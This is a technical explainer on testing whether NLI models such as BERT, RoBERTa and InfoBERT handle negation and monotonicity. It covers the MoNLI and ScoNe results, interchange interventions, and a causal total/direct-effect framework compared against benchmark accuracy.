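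| Accuracy (%) | SNLI before | SNLI after | Under "not" before | Under "not" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.2 | 90.0 |

All four models learned the pattern, but only BERT kept its SNLI accuracy, while the other three lost between 7 and 31 points. One possible reason is that every fine-tuning pair contained "not", so a model could succeed on the test pairs by learning that a narrower noun in the hypothesis always means entailment, without checking for "not". That rule would produce errors on ordinary SNLI pairs.

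The objection is largely right for BERT. A thousand examples raised its accuracy from 2.2% to 90.0% with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere, so BERT was able to learn what it had originally failed at. Most of what it needed came from its earlier training on general text. It reached 96.7% on the negated test pairs without any SNLI training, but only 62.3% without the earlier training on general text.

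The objection explains why the SNLI-trained BERT failed, but the model still had the highest SNLI score, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked a model that got nearly every negated pair wrong.

Success after fine-tuning also does not prove that a model has learned negation in general. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model can improve on one challenge set and still fail another that tests the same phenomenon with, for example, more complex syntax. MoNLI's 200 test pairs are not very varied, since 180 of them involve just three nouns, "dog", "building" and "ball".

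### Swapping internal states between sentences

The fine-tuned BERT could reach its answers in several ways. Geiger, Richardson and Potts wanted to know whether it follows their short procedure, which reverses the word-pair relation if "not" is present. If it does, some internal vector should store the relation, and the later layers should use that vector to produce the answer.

BERT has 12 layers, and each layer produces a vector for every word or marker in the input. The researchers considered 36 locations: the 12 vectors for each of the two substituted nouns, and the 12 for a marker at the start of the input that BERT uses for its final classification. They first trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a feature from a vector. The probes could read the word-pair relation at 34 of the 36 locations. But information can be present in a vector without affecting the answer, so the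 researchers turned to interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's internal state on one input with the state from another. One such intervention goes like this:

1. Run BERT on a pair that goes from "pugs" to "dogs", narrower to broader, and save the vector at the chosen location.
2. Run BERT on a second pair that goes from "trees" to "elms", broader to narrower, under "not". The correct label is entailment.
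3. During this second run, replace the vector at the same location with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Compare BERT's answer with what the procedure predicts. If the vector stores the word-pair relation, BERT should now treat the second pair as narrower to broader under "not", and its answer should change to neutral.

If both pairs had the same word-pair relation, the swap should leave the answer unchanged.

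Running every possible swap at all 36 locations would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers first tried a random sample. They then chose the third-layer vector for the hypothesis's noun and ran about 7 million swaps there, covering every combination of two MoNLI examples. Next, they searched for subsets of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, requiring that some swaps in each subset changed the answer. They found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had produced random answers, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

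A trained network's answers are far from random, so beating random answers is easy. The four subsets together cover 245 examples, about 9% of MoNLI, and the largest involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower nouns. The true match could be greater, because BERT might store the relation in different places for different sentences, or in only part of a vector, and the search method was not guaranteed to find the largest subset. The result is good evidence that BERT follows the procedure for some groups of words, but whether it does so for the rest of MoNLI is unknown.

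*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) later found a much closer match in another BERT model fine-tuned on MoNLI. Its method used training to find combinations of a vector's components that behaved like the variables in the procedure, and swapped only those combinations. In the ninth layer, one set acted as the word-pair relation and another as the presence of negation, and every swap had the predicted effect. A search limited to blocks of individual components gave the predicted effect on at most 60% of swaps.

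However, the set that seemed to store the relation could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each noun. BERT therefore seems to have stored the identities of the two words at that point, rather than the single fact that one was narrower than the other. The 100% should also be treated with some caution because it comes from the same data that the researchers used to find the combinations. They showed on a different task that such a search can find partial matches even in an untrained network, if the network is large enough.

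### Two negations that cancel out

Even a model that followed the procedure perfectly would make mistakes outside MoNLI, because it would not check what "not" applies to or whether a second negation cancels it. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) tests both by expanding each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated pairs into a set of six. In one set, the noun changes from "horse" to "racehorse". "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" has one negation that affects the noun. "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" has two, which cancel out. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation does not affect the noun.

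She and her colleagues took DeBERTa and RoBERTa models already trained on large NLI datasets, including MNLI, and fine-tuned them on MoNLI. Each cell in the table below gives DeBERTa's accuracy first and RoBERTa's second.

| Negations in each sentence | Before MoNLI (%) | After MoNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 / 96.5 | 96.2 / 85.4 |
| One, not affecting the noun | 86.0 / 97.0 | 87.5 / 100 |
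| Two, neither affecting the noun | 81.5 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 100 |
| Two that cancel out | 91.0 / 96.5 | 8.9 / 4.5 |
| One affecting the noun | 5.0 / 3.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Two, one of them affecting the noun | 5.0 / 5.0 | 100 / 100 |

Before fine-tuning on MoNLI, both models behaved almost exactly as if the negations were not there. Ignoring negation gives the right label in four of the six conditions, including the one where two negations cancel out. The high scores in those four conditions also rule out the explanation that the models failed under "not" because they reject entailment whenever they see a negation. Such models would have missed the entailments in all the conditions with negation.

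After fine-tuning on MoNLI, the models did well on the two conditions they had previously failed, but now failed one they had handled before. They did well when the negation didn't affect the noun, so they were not simply reversing the relation whenever they saw "not". But when two negations should have cancelled out, they reversed the relation as if there were only one. Both models averaged about 82% over the six conditions, which hides a score below 10% on one condition.

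BERT showed the same side effect on MED. Adding HELP, a training set made up mostly of downward inferences, to MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on downward pairs from 22.8% to 70.3%. Its accuracy on upward pairs fell from 82.7% to 76.0%, and on 240 upward pairs where two downward operators cancel out, it fell from 74.2% to 28.7%. When Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on upward examples alone or downward examples alone, it improved in that direction and got worse in the other.

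Training on more examples of negation does not necessarily teach a model that negation can reverse entailment. She et al. fine-tuned models on pairs that Hossain et al. made by adding "not" to existing benchmarks. On sentences with one negation affecting the noun, DeBERTa then reached only 37.0% accuracy and RoBERTa 20.5%.

They also tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, in January 2023 by posing the pairs as questions. With the best prompt it averaged 82%, but it scored 69% on pairs with a single negation that affected the noun, and below 50% when there was also a second, irrelevant negation. It did much better at finishing short stories in which a sensible ending depended on a negation, with 92% to 95% of its endings judged coherent. Some of its errors may therefore have come from the question format.

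### Ceiling scores after fine-tuning

Models can now get near-perfect scores on these tests after fine-tuning on examples from the same datasets. She et al. reached 100% in all six conditions by adding training pairs from their own dataset, ScoNe-NLI. In 2026, Tan and Blanco fine-tuned models on each dataset's own training pairs and found near-perfect scores on both MoNLI's negated pairs and ScoNe-NLI. On ScoNe-NLI, BERT-large scored between 93.5% and 98.5% in the six conditions, and RoBERTa-large scored between 97.5% and 100%. RoBERTa-large reached 100% in all six when it was first trained to predict, from one sentence, whether the next would contain a negation.

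These scores measure whether a model can learn the pattern from examples of it. To interpret a ranking by SNLI accuracy, we need to know whether training on SNLI has already taught the model the pattern. After training on SNLI alone, the same two models scored 6.0% on MoNLI's negated pairs. Tan and Blanco's extra training on negation helped only a little, with a best result of 21.5%, still far below chance.

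Their SNLI-trained models also averaged 62.8% and 64.4% on ScoNe-NLI, close to the 67% that a model would get by ignoring negation. Tan and Blanco tested three small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and no NLI fine-tuning, on MoNLI's negated pairs. These models scored between 43.5% and 49.5%, no better than guessing.

A perfect or near-perfect score also shows only that a model can handle the kinds of sentence in its fine-tuning data. After training on MoNLI, RoBERTa scored 100% on sentences with one negation but 4.5% when two negations cancelled out. Training on ScoNe-NLI closes that gap, but its 6,012 training pairs use the same six arrangements of negation as its 1,200 test pairs, and nearly all its negations are "not". A perfect score on it therefore doesn't show whether a model can handle "few", "without" or "if".

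## A causal test of whether predictions follow context and word meaning

Accuracy on a challenge set measures how often a model is right about one kind of sentence. Rozanova and colleagues (2024) instead measured what makes a model's prediction change. They replaced either the context or the word pair in an NLI example and checked whether the prediction changed. The prediction should change when the replacement changes the correct label, which they call sensitivity, and stay the same when the label does, which they call robustness.

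### The same test on arithmetic problems

The method comes from research on arithmetic. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, wanted to know whether language models work out the calculation in a word problem or react to familiar numbers and phrases. They treated each problem as a template with numbers in it, and each template as an arithmetic operation expressed in a particular wording. They then made four kinds of replacement:

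- **New numbers, new answer.** Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends, then 35 candies among 5 friends. The answer goes from 3 to 7.
- **New numbers, same answer.** A school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each, then 65 buildings with 2 each. The answer is 130 both times.
- **New story, new answer.** Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles, who therefore has 17. In the new story, Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 more, which makes 29.
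- **New story, same answer.** A shop orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts. In the new story, 17 friends each need 6 tickets for a ride. The answer is 102 both times.

Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT models. The larger models without instruction tuning (extra training on following instructions) changed their answers almost as often when new numbers left the correct answer the same as when new numbers changed it. Davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, did much better, changing its answer in only 17% of the cases where the correct answer stayed the same. But when the problems had three numbers instead of two, that figure rose to 87%.

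The researchers also checked that these rates depended on solving the problems. When they deleted the question from each problem, the models' answers changed about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed, as expected from guessing.

### How NLI-XY combines contexts and word pairs

An NLI example with a shared context has a similar structure to these word problems, with the context as the template and the word pair in place of the numbers. Rozanova and colleagues had built a suitable dataset, NLI-XY, in 2021. Each example has a context labelled for monotonicity and a word pair labelled for the relation between the words. For instance, the context "I did not eat any ... for breakfast" is downward monotone, and the pair "fruit" and "raspberries" goes from broader to narrower, so the correct label is entailment.

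The contexts come from MED and HELP. Rozanova and colleagues took the part that each premise and hypothesis had in common, leaving out a few examples where the sentences differed in other ways. They kept words such as "every" and "no" in the context because these help determine its monotonicity. Most of the word pairs come from MoNLI, and they added a few phrases by hand, such as "sentence" and "sentence about oranges". They marked which contexts needed a singular, plural or mass noun, then combined contexts and word pairs wherever the grammar allowed.

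The test set has 5,356 examples:

| Word-pair relation, premise to hypothesis | Upward contexts | Downward contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower to broader | 1,103 | 1,066 |
| Broader to narrower | 1,103 | 1,066 |
| Unrelated | 502 | 516 |

Knowing a context's monotonicity therefore gives almost no information about the word-pair relation. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes the two features as independent by construction. If they were correlated, as they might be in ordinary text, a model could get the right label from one without using the other.

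The same word pair appears in many contexts, and the same context appears with many word pairs. The dataset therefore already contains the examples needed to test the effect of changing only the word pair or only the context.

### Desired and undesired routes to a prediction

Rozanova and colleagues describe what might determine a prediction with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two routes are desired:

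- context → monotonicity → correct label → prediction
- word pair → word-pair relation → correct label → prediction

The arrow from the label to the prediction represents a model that combines monotonicity and relation as the rules require, so its prediction changes exactly when the label does. The model does not receive the correct label.

The diagram also has four undesired arrows, each of which bypasses the correct label:

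- **From the context's wording to the prediction.** A model might predict non-entailment because a context contains a word that often appeared with that label in training.
- **From the word pair's wording to the prediction.** Particular nouns might have the same effect.
- **From monotonicity to the prediction.** A model might recognize downward contexts correctly and then predict non-entailment for all of them.
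- **From the word-pair relation to the prediction.** A model might predict entailment whenever the premise has the narrower term, whatever the context.

Researchers cannot change a context's monotonicity in isolation, because doing so requires changing its words. Rozanova and colleagues therefore followed Stolfo and colleagues in making two comparable measurements. They replaced the context with one of the opposite monotonicity for the first measurement and with one of the same monotonicity for the second. If a model uses monotonicity, the first replacement should change its prediction much more often than the second. They did the same for word pairs and their relations.

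### Four averages of one indicator

Let *n* be an example and *n′* the same example after a replacement. Let *y* and *y′* be the model's predictions for them, each either entailment or non-entailment. The change-of-prediction indicator is

CP(*n*, *n′*) = 1 if *y* ≠ *y′*, and 0 if *y* = *y′*.

Each causal effect is the average of this indicator over a set *I* of such pairs:

effect = (1 / |*I*|) × Σ CP(*n*, *n′*), summed over all (*n*, *n′*) in *I*.

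This is simply the share of replacements that changed the prediction. The total causal effect (TCE) uses replacements that change the correct label, so it should be 1. The direct causal effect (DCE) uses replacements that leave the label alone, so it should be 0. The formula is the same for all four quantities, and only the set of replacements differs:

| Quantity | What changes | What stays fixed | Correct label | Interventions |
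|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCE of the context | Context and its monotonicity | Word pair and its relation | Changes | 14,270 |
| TCE of the word pair | Word pair and its relation | Context and its monotonicity | Changes | 22,640 |
| DCE of the context's wording | Context | Its monotonicity; word pair and its relation | Stays the same | 20,910 |
| DCE of the word pair's wording | Word pair | Its relation; context and its monotonicity | Stays the same | 25,960 |

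To make the context interventions, Rozanova and colleagues drew 400 seed examples at random. For each one, they searched NLI-XY for every example with the same word pair and a different context that met the conditions in the table. They made the word-pair interventions in the same way, keeping the context and changing the pair. Their paper gives an example of each kind, with the premise before the slash and the hypothesis after it:

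| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TCE of the context | You can't live without fruit / You can't live without strawberries (non-entailment) | All fruit study English / All strawberries study English (entailment) |
| TCE of the word pair | There's a cat on the pc / There's a cat on the machine (entailment) | There's a cat on the tree / There's a cat on the fruit tree (non-entailment) |
| DCE of the context's wording | He has no interest in seafood / He has no interest in oysters (entailment) | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / the same sentence with "oysters" in place of "seafood" (entailment) |
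| DCE of the word pair's wording | There are no students yet / There are no first-year students yet (entailment) | There are no people yet / There are no women yet (entailment) |

In the first example, "can't" and "without" cancel out, so the original context is upward. "All" then creates a downward context with no negation word. A model that relied on negation words to identify monotonicity would get both contexts wrong.

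An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), defined the effect as the expected prediction after the replacement minus the expected prediction before it. Taken literally, this would give a perfect model a score near 0 if about half the replacements changed entailment to non-entailment and the rest did the opposite, because the changes would cancel out. The indicator in the later version avoids this by counting a change in either direction as 1. Both versions report the same causal effects, so the later formulas seem to describe the same calculation more accurately.

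### What simple predictors would score

The four values are easier to interpret when worked out for some simple rules. The last column gives each rule's expected accuracy on the NLI-XY test set, calculated from the counts above.

| Rule for predicting | TCE, context | DCE, context's wording | TCE, word pair | DCE, word pair's wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always non-entailment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
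| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Word-pair relation only | 0 | 0 | about 0.84 | 0 | 60.2% |
| Monotonicity only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.1% |
| Relation in upward contexts, non-entailment in downward ones | about 0.5 | 0 | about 0.5 | 0 | 80.1% |
| Correct rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A rule that always gives the same answer never changes its prediction, so all four values are 0. A rule that guesses by flipping a fair coin changes its prediction half the time, whether or not the correct label changes, so all four are 0.5. The correct rule changes its prediction exactly when the label changes.

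The relation-only rule predicts entailment when the premise has the narrower term and non-entailment otherwise, in effect treating every context as upward monotone. Replacing the context never changes its prediction, so the rule is perfectly robust to changes in the context's wording but has no sensitivity to changes in monotonicity.

The rule's TCE for word pairs depends on how many interventions use unrelated pairs. In upward contexts, the rule is always right, so its prediction changes whenever the label does. In downward contexts, its prediction also changes when a narrower-to-broader pair replaces a broader-to-narrower one. But if an unrelated pair replaces the broader-to-narrower one, the correct label changes from entailment to non-entailment while the rule predicts non-entailment both times. If unrelated pairs are as common among the interventions as in the test set, this happens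 in about a third of the downward cases, and the overall TCE is about 0.84, compared with 1 if there were no unrelated pairs.

A model that ignored context completely could therefore score well on three of the four measures, and only the TCE of the context would reveal the problem. Accuracy would not, because the relation-only rule scores 60.2% on NLI-XY, only slightly above the 59.5% for always answering non-entailment. The scores are this close even though the relation-only rule uses the word pair correctly in every upward context and the other rule ignores the sentences.

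The monotonicity-only rule predicts entailment in every upward context and non-entailment in every downward one. Its two context scores are perfect, but it is wrong about half the time because it ignores the word pair. Good context scores therefore don't show that a model combines the context with the word pair correctly.

The fifth rule handles upward contexts correctly but predicts non-entailment for every pair in a downward context, as a model might if it had learned to associate negation with non-entailment. Its TCE for the context is 0.5 because replacing the context changes its prediction when the pair goes from narrower to broader, but not when it goes from broader to narrower. A coin flip has the same TCE, but the DCE distinguishes the two because the rule's predictions never change when only the wording does.

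*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls a model "fickle" if a small edit that preserves the correct label changes its prediction, and "obstinate" if its prediction stays the same after an edit that changes the label. Experiments on NLI and paraphrase recognition found that standard training against fickleness can make a model more obstinate. A robustness score alone could make this look like progress. For a similar reason, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tests edits that alter meaning as well as edits that preserve it.

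### Reading intermediate values

Real models seldom score exactly 0 or 1, and an intermediate TCE is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a model guesses entailment with probability *p*, regardless of the sentences. Two of its guesses differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so all four effects have that value. If it guesses entailment 10% of the time, they are all 0.18. The model's DCE is then low enough that it may look fairly robust, only because it rarely predicts entailment.

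The difference between TCE and DCE is more useful, since it is 0 for any such guesser. Rozanova and colleagues report both this difference and the ratio of TCE to DCE. The ratio can mislead when both values are small. A TCE of 0.04 and a DCE of 0.02 give a ratio of 2, as do 0.80 and 0.40, but the first model hardly ever changes its prediction when it should.

Even the difference between the TCE and the DCE can understate how often a model uses the correct rule. Suppose a model follows the rule on a random 80% of examples and flips a coin on the rest. It uses the rule both before and after a replacement 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In the other 36% of cases, at least one prediction is a coin flip, so the prediction changes half the time. The TCE is therefore 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82, and the DCE is 0.18. The difference is 0.64, although the model follows the rule on 80% of examples and is right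 on 90%.

### Consistency without correctness

The indicator records only whether a prediction changed, not whether it was correct. A model that always gave the opposite of the correct label would have zero accuracy but would score the same as the correct rule: 1 on both TCEs and 0 on both DCEs.

This is unlikely for a whole dataset but can happen in part of one. For example, the SNLI-trained BERT nearly always reversed the correct label on MoNLI's negated pairs. If researchers had replaced word pairs only within those negated contexts, its TCE would have been close to 1 and its DCE close to 0. NLI-XY avoids this problem because it includes both upward and downward contexts. A model that labels pairs correctly in one kind of context and reverses the labels in the other won't change its prediction when the context's monotonicity changes.

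A low TCE is easier to interpret than a high one. There are only two labels, so if the correct label changes and the prediction does not, exactly one of the two predictions is right. A model with a TCE of 0 is therefore right on exactly half of the before-and-after examples. If the TCE is 1, the predictions in each pair are either both right or both wrong, and we need the model's accuracy to tell which.

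Stolfo and colleagues addressed this by adding a second measure, based on the probability a model gives the correct answer before and after the replacement. For their arithmetic problems, this measure correlated modestly with accuracy in the expected directions. Templates on which models were more accurate tended to have higher total effects (correlations of 0.24 for numbers and 0.49 for templates) and lower direct effects (−0.26 for numbers and −0.36 for wording). The 2024 NLI study uses only the change-of-prediction indicator.

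### Changing a context changes more than its monotonicity

The TCE combines the effects of the context on the prediction through every path, desired or not. Replacing "You can't live without ..." with "All ... study English" changes the monotonicity, but also the topic, length, grammar and number of negation cues, so any of these could explain a change in the prediction. Comparing the TCE with the DCE helps because the DCE measures how often changes in wording alone change the prediction.

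But the comparison works only if changes in wording are about equally disruptive in both sets of interventions. Contexts with the same monotonicity may be more alike than contexts with opposite monotonicity, particularly in whether they contain "not" or "no". Suppose that 80% of downward contexts and 10% of upward ones contain a negation cue, and that a model reverses the word-pair relation whenever a cue is present. Cue presence then differs between two contexts of opposite monotonicity 74% of the time, so the model's TCE is 0.74. It differs between two contexts of the same monotonicity only about 25% of the time, so the model's DCE is at most 0.25.

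Those scores would suggest that the model uses monotonicity fairly well, but it is only using a cue that often goes with monotonicity. It would fail on "all" and on double negations such as "can't live without". The averages don't show which contexts a model fails on, so finding this shortcut would require separate results for different operators.

MoNLI's sentences allow a more controlled comparison than NLI-XY's, because adding "not" to a sentence changes much less than replacing the whole context. However, they would test only one operator, while NLI-XY covers more.

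The direct arrows from monotonicity and from the word-pair relation to the prediction are also undesired routes, and neither is measured separately. Rozanova and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2023 version and suggested that models which ignored context were using the word-pair relation directly. The rules in the table show that these routes still affect the four values. A model that relies only on the word-pair relation has a context TCE of 0, and one that relies only on monotonicity has a word-pair TCE of 0.

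### Odd sentences and disputed labels

Automatically combining contexts and word pairs produces sentences that nobody would write, such as "All fruit study English". When they built NLI-XY, Rozanova and colleagues argued that monotonicity is regular enough to apply even to strange sentences, so "I did not swim in a person" still entails "I did not swim in an Irishman". They are right about the logic, and strange sentences have the advantage that a model can't have memorized the answers.

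Yet a model may fail on such sentences because they are unlike its training data, even if it handles monotonicity well in ordinary English. This also affects comparisons between models, because several of those in the 2024 study had trained on HELP, an automatically generated training set that is one of the two sources of NLI-XY's contexts. The researchers excluded the HELP contexts used in NLI-XY from that training, but those models still had more practice with this kind of example.

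The labels are also uncertain for some operators. Choi notes that linguists have analyzed "only" as downward monotone in a weaker sense than "not". For example, "Only Tom ate vegetables" entails "Only Tom ate kale" if we assume that Tom ate kale, but otherwise it does not, because he might have eaten only carrots. "Many" can mean a large number or a large proportion, which can lead to different inferences. For words like these, a model's apparent mistake may only reflect a different interpretation of the word.

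A more practical risk is misreading the models' output. NLI models list the three labels in different orders, so a researcher who assumes the wrong order could read contradiction as entailment. The 2023 version includes a warning about this and a request that others check the results before relying on them. The 2024 version leaves out that warning.

### Differences between the intervention sets

Rozanova and colleagues sampled the interventions for TCE and DCE independently, so the two values come from different examples. They use this to explain how a DCE could be slightly higher than the matching TCE.

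The large number of interventions can make the values look more precise than they are. The 14,270 interventions for the TCE of the context come from at most 400 seeds, or about 36 per seed, and those from the same seed all share a word pair. A TCE near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.004 if all 14,270 interventions were independent, and at least 0.025 if all the interventions from a seed gave the same result. The true standard error is probably in between, so a difference of a few hundredths between two models may be due to chance.

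The sets can also differ in a way that larger samples would not fix. Changing the monotonicity never changes the label of an unrelated pair, so the interventions for the TCE of the context must exclude such pairs, but the definition of the matching DCE allows them. Suppose a model correctly predicts non-entailment for unrelated pairs but picks between the two labels at random, with equal probability, for all others. Its TCE is 0.5. If 19% of the DCE interventions have unrelated pairs, as in the NLI-XY test set, its DCE is about 0.4. The gap of 0.1 would wrongly suggest that the model is somewhat sensitive to monotonicity.

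Using only related pairs for both measurements would remove this problem. Without that change, a small positive gap is weak evidence that a model uses monotonicity. A TCE close to 0 is much stronger evidence that it does not, because such a model rarely changes its prediction when a new context changes the correct label.

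## Benchmark scores and causal test results for eight NLI models

Rozanova and colleagues ran their causal test on eight models and compared the results with the models' accuracy on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. The four most accurate models rarely changed their predictions when a new context changed the correct label. The two models that usually changed their predictions in these cases had much lower benchmark scores.

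### The eight models and the HELP dataset

Six of the models come in pairs, each consisting of a model trained on one benchmark and a copy with extra fine-tuning on HELP, the set of mostly downward inferences that improved BERT's results on MED. The three originals are:

- BERT-base, trained on SNLI;
- RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI;
- BART-large, also trained on MNLI. BART is a model of the same generation that first learned language by repairing corrupted text.

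The other two models had far more training data. One is a second RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and FEVER-NLI, a dataset that pairs factual claims with evidence. The other is InfoBERT, which led the public ranking for ANLI in January 2023.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed InfoBERT, a fine-tuning method, to protect models against attacks that replace words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. It adds two terms to the usual training objective. One discourages the model from keeping more information about each word than it needs to predict the label. The other ties the sentence's vector to the words that seem most useful and stable. To find those words, the method estimates how much a small change to each word's vector would harm the prediction, then leaves out the most and least sensitive words.

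InfoBERT improved accuracy against the attacks it was meant for. On SNLI pairs altered to fool a RoBERTa model, RoBERTa scored 19.4% with ordinary training and 42.5% with InfoBERT. Accuracy on unaltered pairs also rose slightly, from 92.6% to 93.3%. However, these attacks never change the correct label, so they test robustness but not sensitivity.

HELP has about 36,000 pairs, which a program made from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts with detailed notes on grammar and meaning. *HELP* describes four steps:

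1. Find sentences that contain an operator such as "every", "no" or "if", or the words "and" or "or".
2. Use the notes to work out whether each position is upward or downward monotone, allowing for operators that cancel out.
3. Replace a word with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, or remove a modifier or part of an "and" or "or" phrase. The monotonicity of the position then determines the label.
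4. Swap the premise and hypothesis to make a second pair, and label that too.

One pair has the premise "Tom bought some Mexican sunflowers for Mary" and the hypothesis "Tom bought some flowers for Mary", and is labeled entailment. The only other label is neutral. There are 21,192 downward examples and 7,784 upward ones. The researchers judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural, including one with the premise "You have no driving happening".

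Rozanova and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half of HELP. They split the dataset by context, as in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), so that no context appeared in both the training and test sets.

### The highest and lowest context sensitivity

The table lists the models in order of accuracy on matched MNLI. All accuracies are two-class. ANLI-R1 is the first round of ANLI. A sensitive model has a TCE close to 1, and a robust one has a DCE close to 0.

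| Model | SNLI (%) | MNLI (%) | ANLI-R1 (%) | Context TCE | Context DCE | Word-pair TCE | Word-pair DCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT | 95.0 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 0.176 | 0.127 | 0.674 | 0.291 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 94.1 | 61.4 | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.613 | 0.343 |
| BART | 93.5 | 94.0 | 59.6 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.618 | 0.342 |
| RoBERTa, four datasets | 94.9 | 93.6 | 81.0 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.682 | 0.294 |
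| BART with HELP | 72.7 | 80.2 | 53.8 | 0.791 | 0.189 | 0.766 | 0.268 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 73.8 | 66.8 | 56.5 | 0.828 | 0.163 | 0.754 | 0.276 |
| BERT with HELP | 75.7 | 62.7 | 50.5 | 0.485 | 0.406 | 0.361 | 0.332 |
| BERT | 76.6 | 62.0 | 56.7 | 0.468 | 0.412 | 0.350 | 0.341 |

InfoBERT has the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks in the table, as well as on mismatched MNLI and the other two rounds of ANLI. Yet when a new context changed the correct label, InfoBERT changed its prediction only 17.6% of the time, barely more than the 12.7% when the correct label stayed the same.

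RoBERTa with HELP scores 27.5 points below InfoBERT on MNLI but does better on three of the four causal measures. It changed its prediction 82.8% of the time when a change of context changed the label and 16.3% of the time when the label stayed the same. For word pairs, its TCE is 0.754 against InfoBERT's 0.674, and its DCE is 0.276 against 0.291. InfoBERT does slightly better on the fourth measure, the context DCE.

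Even InfoBERT's training for robustness has little visible effect on these results. The best comparison is with the RoBERTa trained on four datasets, since Wang and colleagues list the same four for their best ANLI results. The two models have almost equal word-pair DCEs (0.291 and 0.294), and InfoBERT's context DCE is slightly worse. Replacing "students" with "people" is a bigger change than replacing a word with a near-synonym, so training that protects a model against near-synonym replacements may not protect it against this one.

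InfoBERT's context TCE is slightly higher than that of the other three top scorers, so the results give no sign that its design made it less sensitive to context. One detail of the design could have had that effect. When the method looks for useful words, it leaves out those that tend to carry little information, and Wang and colleagues give stopwords (very common words such as "the") as examples. Many stopword lists include "not", "no" and "all", which determine monotonicity.

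In their summary, Rozanova and colleagues also rate the models' context sensitivity, with BERT as "mid" and InfoBERT as "low". These ratings follow the TCE alone and make BERT look better than it is. BERT's TCE exceeds its DCE by only 0.056, about the same as InfoBERT's 0.049. BERT changes its predictions more often than InfoBERT, but almost as often when the correct label stays the same as when it changes.

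### A preference for upward contexts

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that even the highest-scoring models fail to adapt to changes in context and rely too much on the relation between words. They link this to earlier evidence that the RoBERTa model trained on MNLI treats contexts as upward monotone and ignores negation.

The values for the four top scorers broadly fit this account. A model that used only the word-pair relation would have a context TCE of 0 and a word-pair TCE of about 0.84. These four have context TCEs between 0.08 and 0.18 and word-pair TCEs between 0.61 and 0.68.

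Accuracy on monotonicity tests supports the same conclusion. Rozanova and colleagues (2021) tested the three pairs of models on held-out HELP examples, MED and NLI-XY. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning on HELP.

| Accuracy (%) | Held-out HELP | MED | NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 36.7 / 97.6 | 46.1 / 78.2 | 59.0 / 80.7 |
| BART | 43.6 / 89.0 | 46.5 / 77.2 | 60.6 / 79.3 |
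| BERT | 63.6 / 66.8 | 49.4 / 46.1 | 49.1 / 44.8 |

Before training on HELP, RoBERTa and BART scored about 60% on NLI-XY, which is what a model would get by following the word-pair relation and ignoring the context. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score almost the same, but RoBERTa and BART changed their predictions too often to have been doing this. An error breakdown also showed that MNLI-trained models consistently treated downward contexts as upward.

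The causal test is just as useful for interpreting the scores after training on HELP. RoBERTa scores 80.7% on NLI-XY, but a model that handled upward contexts correctly and always answered "non-entailment" in downward ones would score 80.1%. That model's context TCE would be only about 0.5, so RoBERTa's TCE of 0.828 suggests that it distinguishes valid from invalid inferences in many downward contexts.

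Its accuracy also shows that the TCE is not high merely because RoBERTa reverses the right answers.

The word-pair DCEs suggest that the top scorers rely on the particular words in a pair as well as on which word is broader. Replacing a word pair with another that had the same relation changed the prediction about 30% of the time, which would not happen if the models used only the relation. Changing the context changed predictions far less often. Some of the words also make strange sentences when inserted into NLI-XY's contexts, and models may handle these less consistently.

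The claim that the models ignore negation is harder to check with these figures, because NLI-XY's downward contexts include "all" as well as "not" and the averages do not separate them. In the ScoNe study, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models behaved almost exactly as if negations were absent, which is more direct evidence.

### Similar accuracy and different behaviour

The four models with the highest MNLI scores, which are within 0.7 points of each other, all behave alike when the context changes. The difference between TCE and DCE ranges only from −0.027 for RoBERTa to 0.049 for InfoBERT. Gaps this small can come from sampling or from the extra unrelated word pairs in the DCE set. Rozanova and colleagues nevertheless say their results strongly support the view that models with similar benchmark accuracy can behave very differently.

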